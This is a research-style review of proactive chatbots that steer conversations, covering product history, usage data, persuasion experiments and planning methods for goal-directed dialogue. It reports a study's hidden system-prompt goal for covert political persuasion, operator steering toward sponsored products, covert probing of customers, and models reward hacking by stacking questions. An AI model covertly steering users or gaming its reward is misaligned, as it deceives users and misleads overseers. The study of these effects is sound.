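# Proactive AI systems that steer conversations, and their influence on what people think

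## What does it mean for an AI system to steer a conversation?

An AI system steers a conversation when it leads the user toward an outcome that was set in advance and did not come from the user's request. This outcome, or objective, might be a purchase, a belief or a longer session. Steering has become a practical matter because chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now ask questions, propose next steps and sometimes send the first message, as well as answering. This gives whoever sets their instructions or training an opportunity to influence what users think and do, and researchers have begun to measure the size of that influence.

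Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. The company or person who puts a model into a product is called the operator. Operators write a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees. With a paragraph in the system prompt, a bank can turn a general-purpose model into a friendly assistant that answers questions about mortgages, and with one more sentence it can tell the model which mortgage to recommend.

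### Reactive and proactive systems

A reactive system responds only to what the user asks. *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational AI* (Deng, 2026) describes typical conversational systems this way, with the user leading and the system following. A proactive system takes the initiative by asking questions, making suggestions, changing the subject or starting the conversation. *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2023) defines proactivity as the capability "to create or control the conversation by taking the initiative" while anticipating the effects on the system or the user.

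Researchers disagree about what counts as proactive. Deng and colleagues include clarifying questions. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models contribute useful things that nobody requested, excludes them, along with ordinary instruction-following and flattering sign-offs. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that people often apply the word to simple reminders and recommendations, which work differently from a system that anticipates a user's goals and acts on them. The broad definition is more useful for studying influence, because even a modest question affects what the user thinks about next.

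A more serious problem is that some definitions of proactivity include a target, which confuses who leads the conversation with whose goal the lead serves. Deng and colleagues introduce proactive systems as ones that lead the conversation toward predefined targets or goals "from the system side", and *ProactiveEval* (2025), another test of such systems, also includes guidance toward specific targets. But a system can also take the lead on the user's behalf. Research on human-computer interaction has long studied "mixed-initiative" systems, which *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) summarises as those in which person and machine each take or give up control as needed in pursuit of a joint goal.

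### Initiative, steering and persuasion

Persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or action through communication. It often occurs with initiative and steering, but each of the three can occur without the other two.

A system that asks a clarifying question takes the initiative in a conversation without steering it. If a user asks for a train to Newcastle and the system asks which Newcastle, the system briefly leads, but the user still chooses the destination.

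Steering a conversation without persuading the user is a standard research task. In what Deng and colleagues call target-guided dialogue, the system receives a target topic that the user does not know about. The conversation starts on an arbitrary topic, and the system has to reach the target over several turns while keeping each transition natural. In their example, the system moves from music to K-pop to the band Blackpink, and it can succeed without changing the user's opinion of the band.

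An AI system can persuade without steering when the user asks to be persuaded. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, gives an example in which a user says taxes are bad and invites the assistant to change their mind. In the approved reply, the assistant argues for taxes. It is trying to persuade the user, but the user set that objective and knows what it is.

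An AI system can steer a conversation without taking the initiative, although proactivity gives it more occasions to do so. Steering without initiative is easier to miss. OpenAI's list of ways to steer includes concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, and a system can do either while answering a direct question. For example, a user might ask which savings accounts pay the most, and the system might leave out competitors' accounts because the operator instructed it to. A system might also answer every question correctly but in instalments because the operator wants longer sessions. In that case, it steers without taking the initiative or trying to change anyone's mind.

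The definition also covers steering that isn't bad for the user, so whether a given case is wrong is a separate question. For example, Deng and colleagues describe "prosocial" systems, which respond to a user who is planning to cheat by guiding the conversation toward accepted social norms.

### One request, four replies

Suppose someone tells the assistant in a money-management app that they take home £2,400 a month and never have anything left, and asks for help with a household budget. The assistant might do any of the following.

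(a) It answers, dividing the £2,400 among rent, food, transport, bills and savings.

(b) It first asks whether the income is the same every month, since a budget for irregular pay needs a larger buffer.

(c) It draws up the budget, puts £150 a month into savings, and recommends a savings account whose provider pays the operator for each new customer.

(d) It draws up the same budget, says that a guaranteed monthly payment from the government would close the gap, and adds a sentence or two on why such a policy makes sense.

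| Reply | Objective | Who set it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Answer | A workable budget | The user | The objective and the reply |
| (b) Clarifying question | A workable budget | The user | The objective, and usually the reason for the question |
| (c) Sponsored product | A new account with the sponsor | The operator, for the sponsor | The recommendation; the payment behind it only if the app discloses it |
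| (d) Policy argument | Support for a policy | The operator | The argument; nothing marks it as advocacy |

In (c) and (d) the user can read the whole reply but cannot see why some of the words are there. This makes steering hard to recognise from a single transcript, because an assistant with no sponsor might recommend the same account for its rate, if that was the best available. It helps to compare the reply with what the assistant would have written had nobody given it the objective. Questions are ambiguous in the same way, since an assistant can ask "How much do you have set aside for emergencies?" to help with the budget or to prepare a sales pitch.

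Experiments have tested close counterparts of both steering replies. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants set up a savings plan and choose between two index-fund providers, one of which was certain to leave them better off. Some participants first talked to a chatbot whose instructions promoted a randomly chosen provider. The policy argument has an even closer counterpart. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and, for one group of users, added a passage to its system prompt under the heading "Private confidential goals". The passage directed the model to watch for talk of jobs, money or taxes, which would include a request for help with a budget. The model was then to slip in one or two sentences for or against universal basic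 income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached, at most once per conversation and only where it fitted.

Published rules do not make such objectives visible by default. The Model Spec says the assistant must never pursue an agenda of its own, but it also tells models to keep the text of an operator's instructions private unless told otherwise. It generally allows operators to have a model argue one side of a political issue, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know an operator has done this. The parts that protect users also describe an intention. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a target and says the company's models do not yet fully meet it.

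### Kinds of persuasion

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" as a broad term whose two main types are rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is a type of manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for the rational kind and contrasts it with manipulation.

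El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who tries to motivate a client both by citing the proven health benefits of exercise and by shaming the client's body. A chatbot can just as easily mix the two over a long conversation.

Persuasion can also be overt or stealthy, depending on what the user knows about the conversation. Overt persuasion takes place in a conversation openly devoted to arguing for a position. In stealth persuasion, the system slips in arguments without telling the user, who began the conversation for another purpose, as in the example of the budget with a policy argument. This distinction alone does not settle whether the influence is rational or manipulative. A chatbot can use invented statistics while arguing openly, and a covert aside can be true and relevant. Many philosophers include covertness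 in their definition of manipulation, but others dispute this, so they disagree about whether an honest argument with a hidden purpose is manipulative.

### How experiments measure influence

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used the usual design in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to a text conversation with an AI persuader, with a human persuader, or with a chatbot about a neutral, non-political topic, and rated the stance again afterwards. The persuasive effect is the average difference in final ratings between those who talked to a persuader and those who had the neutral chat, adjusted for their initial ratings.

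Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference that appears later should come from the conversation. The control group has a neutral chat, called an "active control", to account for any change caused by chatting with a machine for 15 minutes or answering the same question twice. If the persuaded group goes from 40 to 52 and the control group from 40 to 42, the effect is 10 points, not the 12 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine.

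Researchers often call these scale points "percentage points", but the same term also describes other quantities. Greubel and colleagues found that their chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 when it promoted the worse one. Each point there represents one person in every hundred. When Hackenburg and colleagues studied charitable giving, a percentage point meant one hundredth of a £1 bonus, or an extra penny per person on average. So a "10-point effect" might mean that opinion became slightly more favorable on average, that 10 more people in every 100 chose a product, or that the average gift rose by 10p.

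Expressing effects in standard deviations partly solves this problem. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and dividing an effect by it gives a figure that doesn't depend on how many points the scale has. Velez and colleagues report their results in several units, so we can convert between them. One overt conversation moved attitudes to basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, so one standard deviation in their data is about 0.49 ÷ 0.36 = 1.36 points. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.034 × 1.36 = 0.046 points, which rounds to the 0.05 they report.

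That conversion holds only for those people and those questions. In a more divided population, the standard deviation would be larger, so 0.36 standard deviations would be a larger change in opinion.

Yes-or-no measures are harder still to convert. Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as an imaginary ballot, counting support as a yes and any other answer, including neutral, as a no. On that measure, the overt conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the stealth treatment by 1. No fixed formula converts the overt effect of 0.36 standard deviations into 21 points, because the vote changes only when people move into or out of support. Someone who goes from strongly to somewhat opposed changes the average but not the vote, while many neutral people each moving slightly toward support can change the vote substantially. The ballot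 measure is also cruder. The stealth effect in standard deviations was just distinguishable from zero, but on the ballot its margin of error ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Comparisons are safest between groups in the same study that answered the same question.

The average effect also depends on who is included. In a survey experiment, nearly everyone assigned to a persuasive conversation has one, but in everyday use many people never see the message. In the study by Velez and colleagues, 40% of the stealth group had no conversation in which basic income came up. The study's estimate of 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, which means it averages over everyone in the group, including those people. An operator would care about this figure because it estimates the effect of turning on the instruction across all users. Including everyone also keeps the comparison fair. People who talk to a chatbot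 about money probably differ from people who don't, so an analysis of only those who did would lose the benefit of random assignment.

Being in the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation that argued the intended side. Dividing the headline effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.067 on people who did receive the message; Velez and colleagues report 0.068 from unrounded figures. The estimate assumes that the hidden instruction could change attitudes only through those conversations, and that it never prevented one from happening. If both assumptions hold, the effect was twice the headline figure but still less than a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation.

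## How far have chatbots moved from answering to taking the initiative?

Until recently, chatbots acted only when someone sent them a message. Since September 2025, ChatGPT has been able to start conversations itself, and a year later OpenAI began selling an assistant that works across a user's apps and looks for things to do. The best record of everyday use suggests that ChatGPT also ends its replies with questions or offers much more often than it did in 2023, and that users often go along with them.

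### Before the current products

Chatbots have asked questions from the beginning. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's own sentences into questions. It kept people talking, but it could not work out what they needed.

Software that anticipates needs came out of separate research, which *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces back to the 1990s. One early mixed-initiative system, from 1996, observed what its user was doing and kept supplying related information. Another, LookOut, which Eric Horvitz described in 1999, found dates and events in emails and offered to add them to the calendar.

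The first assistants built on large language models took less initiative than LookOut. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, to follow instructions, so the user had to supply one. In 2025 Liu and colleagues still described most such systems as passive respondents.

One obstacle is knowing when to speak. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, predict who would talk next in group chats. It was right 70% of the time when the last speaker had addressed someone in particular, but only 12% of the time when anyone could have answered, which is no better than guessing. Their own prototype instead generated possible remarks in the background, rated how much each was worth saying, and used the ratings to decide whether to join in. People preferred it to a system that predicted the next speaker more than 82% of the time.

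### Products that open the conversation

On 25 September 2025 OpenAI released Pulse, a daily digest, to ChatGPT Pro subscribers. In *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the company argued that a chatbot that only answers is limited to what people know to ask for and leaves the next step to them. Each night Pulse went through the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback, as well as their email and calendar if connected. It then did research and presented the results as a set of cards in the morning. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) reported that users got five to ten cards a day, and described each as a possible excuse to start a conversation.

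Pulse also asked questions. In one of OpenAI's screenshots, it asks what kind of hotel the user likes and offers three answers, to shape the next day's cards. Each digest had an end, and cards disappeared after a day unless the user saved or asked about them. OpenAI presented this as evidence that it hadn't built Pulse to keep people scrolling. But according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, the system also drew on news and on topics related to those the user had already explored, so the user didn't choose all the subjects.

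OpenAI had hoped to offer Pulse to everyone, but retired it in under nine months, while it was still limited to Pro subscribers. Tech Dev Notes' *Scheduled tasks rollout* (2026) dates the start of the phase-out to 17 June 2026. OpenAI explained that proactive features had proved most useful when they were personal, led to action and let the user direct them.

Scheduled tasks, which replaced Pulse, give the user more of the initiative. The user describes a job, such as watching a web page, and the system does it on a schedule. The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant* reports that tasks run at most once an hour, that monitoring tasks send an alert only when something changes, and that all tasks pause if the user becomes inactive. Users can still let the system choose the subject. OpenAI suggested that people who missed Pulse ask for daily suggestions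 based on their past chats and emails, which is close to what Pulse did.

In August 2026 OpenAI also let outside events start a task. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers can have ChatGPT respond when an email arrives, when someone posts in a Slack channel, or when a proposed code change on GitHub is updated. Free users can have up to three active scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day.

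The largest step so far came on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI launched "dots", which *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) presented as a rival to Meta's assistant Muse. A dot is an agent, a system that can carry out tasks as well as talk. It keeps working between conversations, without the user having to specify each job. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says dots "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks whether the shop matches prices, and starts a refund request once the user approves. In another, it spots an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal.

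A dot can also message people when they don't have ChatGPT open. *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade* (Sood, 2026) reported on 29 October that American Pro subscribers could exchange texts with their dot through Google Messages or iMessage, and that the dot could send updates, photos and voice notes unprompted. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) adds that American Plus users also got Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval.

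Other companies are building similar products. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) compares dots with OpenClaw, Grok Bots and Muse. Their business models differ. Muse is free, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the technology newsletter Platformer. Meta would therefore earn more when Muse's suggestions lead to a purchase.

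### How often users follow a suggestion

Most of these features are too new for independent researchers to have studied them in use. There is better evidence on the questions and offers that chatbots put at the end of ordinary replies, such as "Would you like me to turn this into a meal plan?"

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who requested them under their European legal right to see the data a company holds about them, then donated them. The histories run from December 2022 to January 2026 and contain about 825,000 turns, each a user's message and ChatGPT's response. The paper analyzes about 756,000 of these turns, leaving out the rest mainly because too few participants were active in the first and last months. Most earlier collections came from people who chose which conversations to share or knew that researchers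 would see them, whereas these participants had mostly used ChatGPT without a study in mind.

Karnam and colleagues counted a ChatGPT response as an attempt at steering if it ended with a follow-up question or a request for more information. They then used GPT-4o to compare the response with the user's next message and classify whether the user had gone along with the attempt. They labeled a conversation "followed" if the user went along at least once, and "not followed" if it contained attempts at steering but the user went along with none of them.

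| | Followed | Not followed | No suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 18.3% | 24.6% | 57.1% |
| Conversations | 30.1% | 30.2% | 39.7% |

ChatGPT made a suggestion in 42.9% of turns, and users followed about 43% of those suggestions (18.3 ÷ 42.9). Users followed at least one suggestion in about 11% of conversations before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and in almost 50% afterwards.

How often people followed ChatGPT's suggestions also depended on how they were using it. They followed at least one suggestion in 42.3% of conversations when they treated it as a companion, 34.4% when they treated it as an assistant carrying out tasks, and 25.3% when they used it as an adviser. In more than half of the adviser conversations, ChatGPT made suggestions and the user followed none.

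Karnam and colleagues infer that people in personal or emotional conversations are more likely to follow the model's lead. That may be right, but role-play was the most common companion topic, at 43%. "What do you do next?" is a normal part of a role-playing game, so answering it is weak evidence that someone is easily led.

### What the count can and cannot show

Karnam and colleagues call all of this steering, but their measure is an incomplete measure of initiative. Most closing questions needn't lead toward an outcome that anyone set in advance, yet the measure counts a user who answers a clarifying question such as "Which Newcastle?" as successfully steered. It also misses steering inside the answer itself, such as leaving out a competitor's savings account.

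The labels are also rough. GPT-4o's steering labels matched human judgments 75% of the time in a sample of 50 conversations. One mistaken "followed" is enough to change the label of a whole conversation, so errors matter more in long conversations.

Even if every label is correct, longer conversations could also raise the headline figure without any change in how ChatGPT or its users behave from one turn to the next. If users follow a suggestion in 10% of turns, independently of what happened before, the chance of at least one followed suggestion is 19% (1 − 0.9²) in a two-turn conversation and 47% (1 − 0.9⁶) in a six-turn conversation. Conversations with followed suggestions got longer after GPT-4o. Karnam and colleagues take this as a sign that steering deepens engagement, but a longer conversation also has more chances to include a followed suggestion.

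I would put less weight on the "almost 50%" than on the direction of the change.

 

Karnam and colleagues also write that conversations without any suggestion remained the majority throughout. If so, fewer than half contained a suggestion. Conversations with only rejected suggestions made up 30% of the total, so almost half cannot also have contained a followed one. The majority claim and the "almost half" figure may describe different quantities.

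The study also misses people who leave after a closing question, because it can judge a suggestion only when the user replies. It excludes single-turn conversations and cannot score the last suggestion in any conversation, so the true rate at which people follow suggestions is probably below 43%. The participants were also heavy users, since taking part required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and 300 people cannot represent everyone who uses ChatGPT.

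The increase is probably real, because the same model labelled the early and late conversations, and a constant error rate would not by itself make suggestions more common from turn to turn. The study shows that ChatGPT takes the lead more often, but it doesn't show whether this changes minds, because nobody measured what the participants believed or bought before or after.

### Do clarifying questions make people less careful?

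A system's question can affect how people treat its next answer, even when the question is only meant to help. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people, who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half received a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

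Every scenario had three firm requirements. Of the three recommendations each participant received, one met all the requirements and the other two each broke one. In the smart-lock scenario, for example, the user needed the lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, follow that preference, and then recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could catch the mistake by checking the recommendation against them.

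| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all answers | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty answers | 39% | 52% |
| Felt the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

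Participants who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and more satisfied than the others. They asked less often for changes to suit their tastes, presumably because the assistant had already taken those into account. They also checked the answers less. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones, so the questions made people more willing to accept either kind, with little sign that they became worse at telling the two apart. Participants who had answered questions described the mistake in 30% of faulty answers, compared with 38% for the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

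The clearest sign of misplaced confidence is that participants who answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of its faulty answers when the mistake concerned a part of the decision it had asked about, and 43% when it concerned the part it hadn't. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make that part of the task feel settled, or that people may look less closely at a paragraph that reflects their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Some of the time saved may be harmless, since people who have just weighed the options can read about them faster.

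General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups. A company that monitored only trust and satisfaction would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in checking.

The experiment differed from ordinary use in ways that limit how far its results apply. Participants did not have to use the lock or take the trip, and they were told to compare each answer with the requirements, which may have made them more careful than they would be at home. The assistant also had no hidden objective. An operator with one might benefit from the same drop in scrutiny, but the experiment did not test that.

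### Writing partners and the sense of control

Researchers studying writing software have looked more closely at how unrequested help feels. For *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), Zhang, Davis and colleagues gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor to use for a week. Participants set up their own AI "partners", such as one that looks for missing evidence, and chose when each could step in. When a writer paused, finished a sentence or selected text, a model checked whether any partner had something relevant to offer. If so, a small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it.

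Writers ignored 58% of the 1,100 tags and 64% of those that appeared after a pause, when they were often thinking rather than stuck. In 22% of cases they had the partner write or revise text, and they kept 84% of what it produced.

Participants found the tags unobtrusive because they were small, off to the side and easy to ignore. They generally preferred suggestions phrased as questions. One said that questions gave "the impression that I have still everything under control". But people can feel in control when they aren't, since a question still directs their attention, and the people in the clarifying-questions experiment checked less after being asked. Some of the writers saw a risk in the button that has the AI write the text. One thought the editor shouldn't always offer it, because people would end up clicking it every time.

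Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group that received instructions instead of questions, so the evidence for the preference is what participants said in interviews. The editor also earned an excellent usability score, but Zargham and colleagues point out that researchers have validated the standard usability scales only for reactive systems. Those scales don't measure whether an interruption was welcome or whether the user agreed to it.

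In *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) had eleven engineers write one short story with a system that offered ideas after 20 seconds without typing, and another with an ordinary chatbot that they had to prompt. The engineers rated the proactive system higher for helping them express themselves. Their ratings of control and ownership did not differ significantly between the two systems, but a study this small could easily have missed a moderate drop.

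In interviews, however, participants complained of bad timing and a loss of control. One called the system meddlesome but admitted that it was useful to have it thinking in the background. Another liked suggestions about phrasing but felt unrequested ideas about the story's theme invaded "my territory". Yoshida and colleagues suggest that participants kept their sense of ownership partly because people find it easier to discard a result when they haven't put effort into a prompt.

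A second experiment, with ten engineers, compared two proactive versions of the system. One chose its suggestions using only the text, and the other also used typing speed, pauses and edits. Participants opened 7.4% of the inline suggestions from the text-only version and 20.5% from the other, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Most participants noticed no difference between the versions.

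## How does a system plan a conversation toward a chosen outcome?

To lead a conversation toward a goal, a system has to decide when to speak and what to say at each turn. The best reply is sometimes one that makes no visible progress. Researchers usually study this by giving a system a goal, letting it talk to a person or another model, and counting how often it succeeds.

### Topics, bargains and probes

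The simplest version is target-guided dialogue, as in the earlier example of moving a chat from music to Blackpink. *Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation* (2019) describes a system that steers toward a target, such as e-books, by choosing keywords for its replies. The system learned from everyday conversations which keywords tend to follow one another, and a rule moved its choices closer to the target as the chat went on. Keywords are often only loosely connected, so some later systems described in Deng and colleagues' survey plan the route with knowledge graphs, which map how facts and concepts relate.

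A system steering a conversation toward a target word such as "e-books" could bring it up immediately, but that would sound odd. *Dynamic Knowledge Routing Network For Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation* (2020) therefore treats smooth transitions and reaching the target as competing objectives. It counts the target as reached when either speaker uses the word or a similar one, so the system can succeed by saying "e-books" itself.

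Deng, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents* that the task also places no limits on which targets a system may pursue. They compare abrupt changes of topic to aggressive sales tactics.

Negotiation and persuasion are harder because the other person has to agree. In one common test, a system haggles over the price of an item. In another, it asks someone to donate to Save the Children. At each turn, the system picks a strategy, such as making a counteroffer or appealing to emotion, and then writes a message that uses it.

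A system can also steer a conversation to obtain information. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Proactive Information Probing*, built a customer-service chatbot that gathers market intelligence while it answers questions. In their example, a customer asks why the price of iron ore is still rising when inventories look bad. The chatbot replies that prices have been volatile, then asks whether the customer has been tracking inventories. The customer describes a serious backlog, which is what the company wanted to find out. At each turn, the system decides only whether to probe or wait.

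### A conversation as a series of decisions

Researchers often describe these tasks as a sequential decision problem, known in mathematics as a Markov decision process. It has five parts.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | The situation at a given turn, including the system's estimate of the user | The user is doubtful |
| Action, a | The system's next move | Ask about the user's concerns |
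| Transition, P(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a turns state s into state s′ | A 60% chance that a doubtful user becomes open |
| Reward, r(t) | A score for what happened at turn t | 1 if the user agrees, otherwise 0 |
| Policy, π | The rule that picks an action in each state | Ask about concerns first, then make the request |

The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect over the conversation:

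J(π) = E[ r(1) + γ r(2) + γ² r(3) + … + γᵀ⁻¹ r(T) ]

T is the maximum number of turns. E is the expected value, an average over everything the user might do, weighted by probability. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Planning means finding the policy π with the highest J(π).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user is doubtful and the system has two turns left. It earns 1 if the user agrees, and γ is 1. A direct request wins agreement 20% of the time, loses the user 30% of the time and leaves them doubtful 50% of the time. Asking about the user's concerns can't win agreement by itself. It loses 10% of users, leaves 30% doubtful and makes 60% open to the idea, and an open user agrees to a request half the time. The chances of success are:

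- Two requests in a row: 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.30
- Concerns first, then a request: 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.36

A system that looked only one turn ahead would make the request, which has a 20% chance of immediate agreement. The best two-turn policy is to ask about concerns instead.

Which plan is better depends on the discount γ and the transition probabilities. If γ is below about 0.77, agreement on the second turn counts for so little that the direct request is the better plan. If asking about concerns made only 40% of users open and left 50% doubtful, the two plans would tie at 0.30. A planner therefore needs good estimates of how people react.

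In practice, the system can't observe the state directly. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to persuade residents to leave before a wildfire arrives. The paper defines the state as the resident's beliefs, emotions and sense of risk, but the system receives only what the resident types, and it works from a numerical summary of the most recent messages.

Designers also have to choose what to reward. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng et al. (2026) train a system to make charity appeals. It earns points when the person agrees to donate and for the final donation, and loses points if the person changes their mind. Huang and colleagues penalise a probing question that the customer refuses, reward waiting after a refusal, and penalise waiting too long. This scoring trains the system to drop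 a refused question and return to it later.

### Three ways to build it

The simplest method is to write the objective into the system prompt and let the model choose its own moves. This can be enough. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,200 simulated customers. The model never collected the target information when instructed only to help, but it succeeded in 86% of conversations when also instructed to probe.

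A second method adds a separate planner, which picks the next move and leaves the wording to the language model. When Huang and colleagues added a small module that decided when to probe simulated customers for information, success rose only from 86% to 87%. But the customers refused or ignored 25% of the probes, down from 50%, and the average conversation shortened from 3.1 turns to 1.9. With a weaker model, Qwen3 8B, success rose more, from 61% to 74%. Every simulated customer had the information the chatbot was looking for, so a real company would probably see lower success rates. The version with the module also did best in a test with six people, but that is too few for a firm conclusion.

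A planner can also look ahead, as a chess program does. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) used ChatGPT to play both the persuader and the listener in possible continuations of a charity appeal. ChatGPT also estimated the chance that each continuation would lead to a donation. The planner simulated promising moves more often, then chose the move it had tried most.

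Search was used partly because there was no clear human pattern to copy. Models trained or prompted to predict a human persuader's next move were right at most 18–25% of the time. In a test, 40 crowdworkers talked to the search-based system and 35 to plain ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated the search-based system as more convincing and less manipulative. The average stated probability of donating was 0.79 for people who talked to the search-based system and 0.73 for those who talked to plain ChatGPT, but with so few people, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The most thorough search took more than 12 minutes, which is far too slow for a live chat.

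The third method is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries moves and training makes those that led to high rewards more likely. It can train a planner or the language model itself. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, compared all three methods on the same tasks. They first trained a small planner to copy the strategies in human dialogues, then improved it with reinforcement learning. Their results come from simulations in which ChatGPT played the system, the user and the judge.

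| Simulated task | Prompt only | Planner copying human examples | Same planner after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining: deals reached | 38% | 66% | 61% |
| Bargaining: average gain for the buyer | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Emotional support: success | 77% | 73% | 85% |
| Tutoring: success | 69% | 80% | 84% |

In the bargaining task, the system was the buyer. Its gain was 1 if it paid its own target price, and 0 if it paid the seller's target price or the negotiation failed. Reinforcement learning raised the average gain from 0.228 to 0.338, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 66.5% to 61.2%. This works out to an average gain per completed deal of about 0.34 before and 0.55 after. The reward favoured a low price, so the planner learned to push harder for one, even though more negotiations failed. An operator who cared more about closing deals would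 have needed a different reward.

Reinforcement learning can also make the language model itself more persuasive. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small model to persuade one other model, and it also became better at persuading two models that were not used in training. The small model was still less persuasive than the leading models of the time.

The largest live test covered here comes from Fliggy, Alibaba's travel business. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to contact hotel managers and ask them to lower their prices. In 9,653 real conversations, it reached agreement on 25.3% of price requests, close to the rate of the company's human negotiators and above the existing system's 19.3%. But the existing system was an older design that classified the manager's intent, so the six-point gain reflects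 both a newer language model and reinforcement learning. The rewards used in training came from a model trained on human preferences, an AI judge and a set of fixed rules, which scored the replies but didn't directly measure whether the manager finally agreed.

Zeng and colleagues scored replies because a reward that arrives only at the end of a long conversation gives little information about which replies led to it. But scoring replies one at a time can favour what works in the immediate turn over what works across the whole conversation, as making the direct request does in the invented example.

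*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that training on whole simulated conversations did not prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better. Models learned to stack several questions in one reply and to offer multiple-choice questions because the scoring model rated such replies highly. A chatbot may therefore ask more questions because of a flaw in its training, even if no one planned to steer the user.

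### Practising on simulated people

Most of these gains come from conversations with simulated users, because training can require thousands of conversations and holding them with real people would be slow and expensive. The results may not hold for real people.

For the wildfire study, Zhang and colleagues built a planner that learned from recorded dialogues which persuasion styles had worked, then chose a style, such as empathetic or directive, at each turn. They compared it with the same model using a plain prompt.

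| Who played the residents | Plain prompt: agreed to leave | Planner: agreed to leave |
|---|---|---|
| First simulator | 81% | 63% |
| Human participants | 74% | 79% |
| Revised simulator | 88% | 92% |

The planner lost the comparison in the first simulation but won it with people. Zhang and colleagues then made the simulated residents harder to persuade. For example, a driver would not agree without a concrete transport plan. The planner won that comparison too.

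The human result is weaker than it looks because the percentages are averages across nine characters, some of them played by only two or three participants. Across all conversations, the planner persuaded 44 of 54 residents and the plain prompt persuaded 42 of 54. The participants were also acting and faced no real fire. The study is better evidence that the first simulator was misleading than that the planner works.

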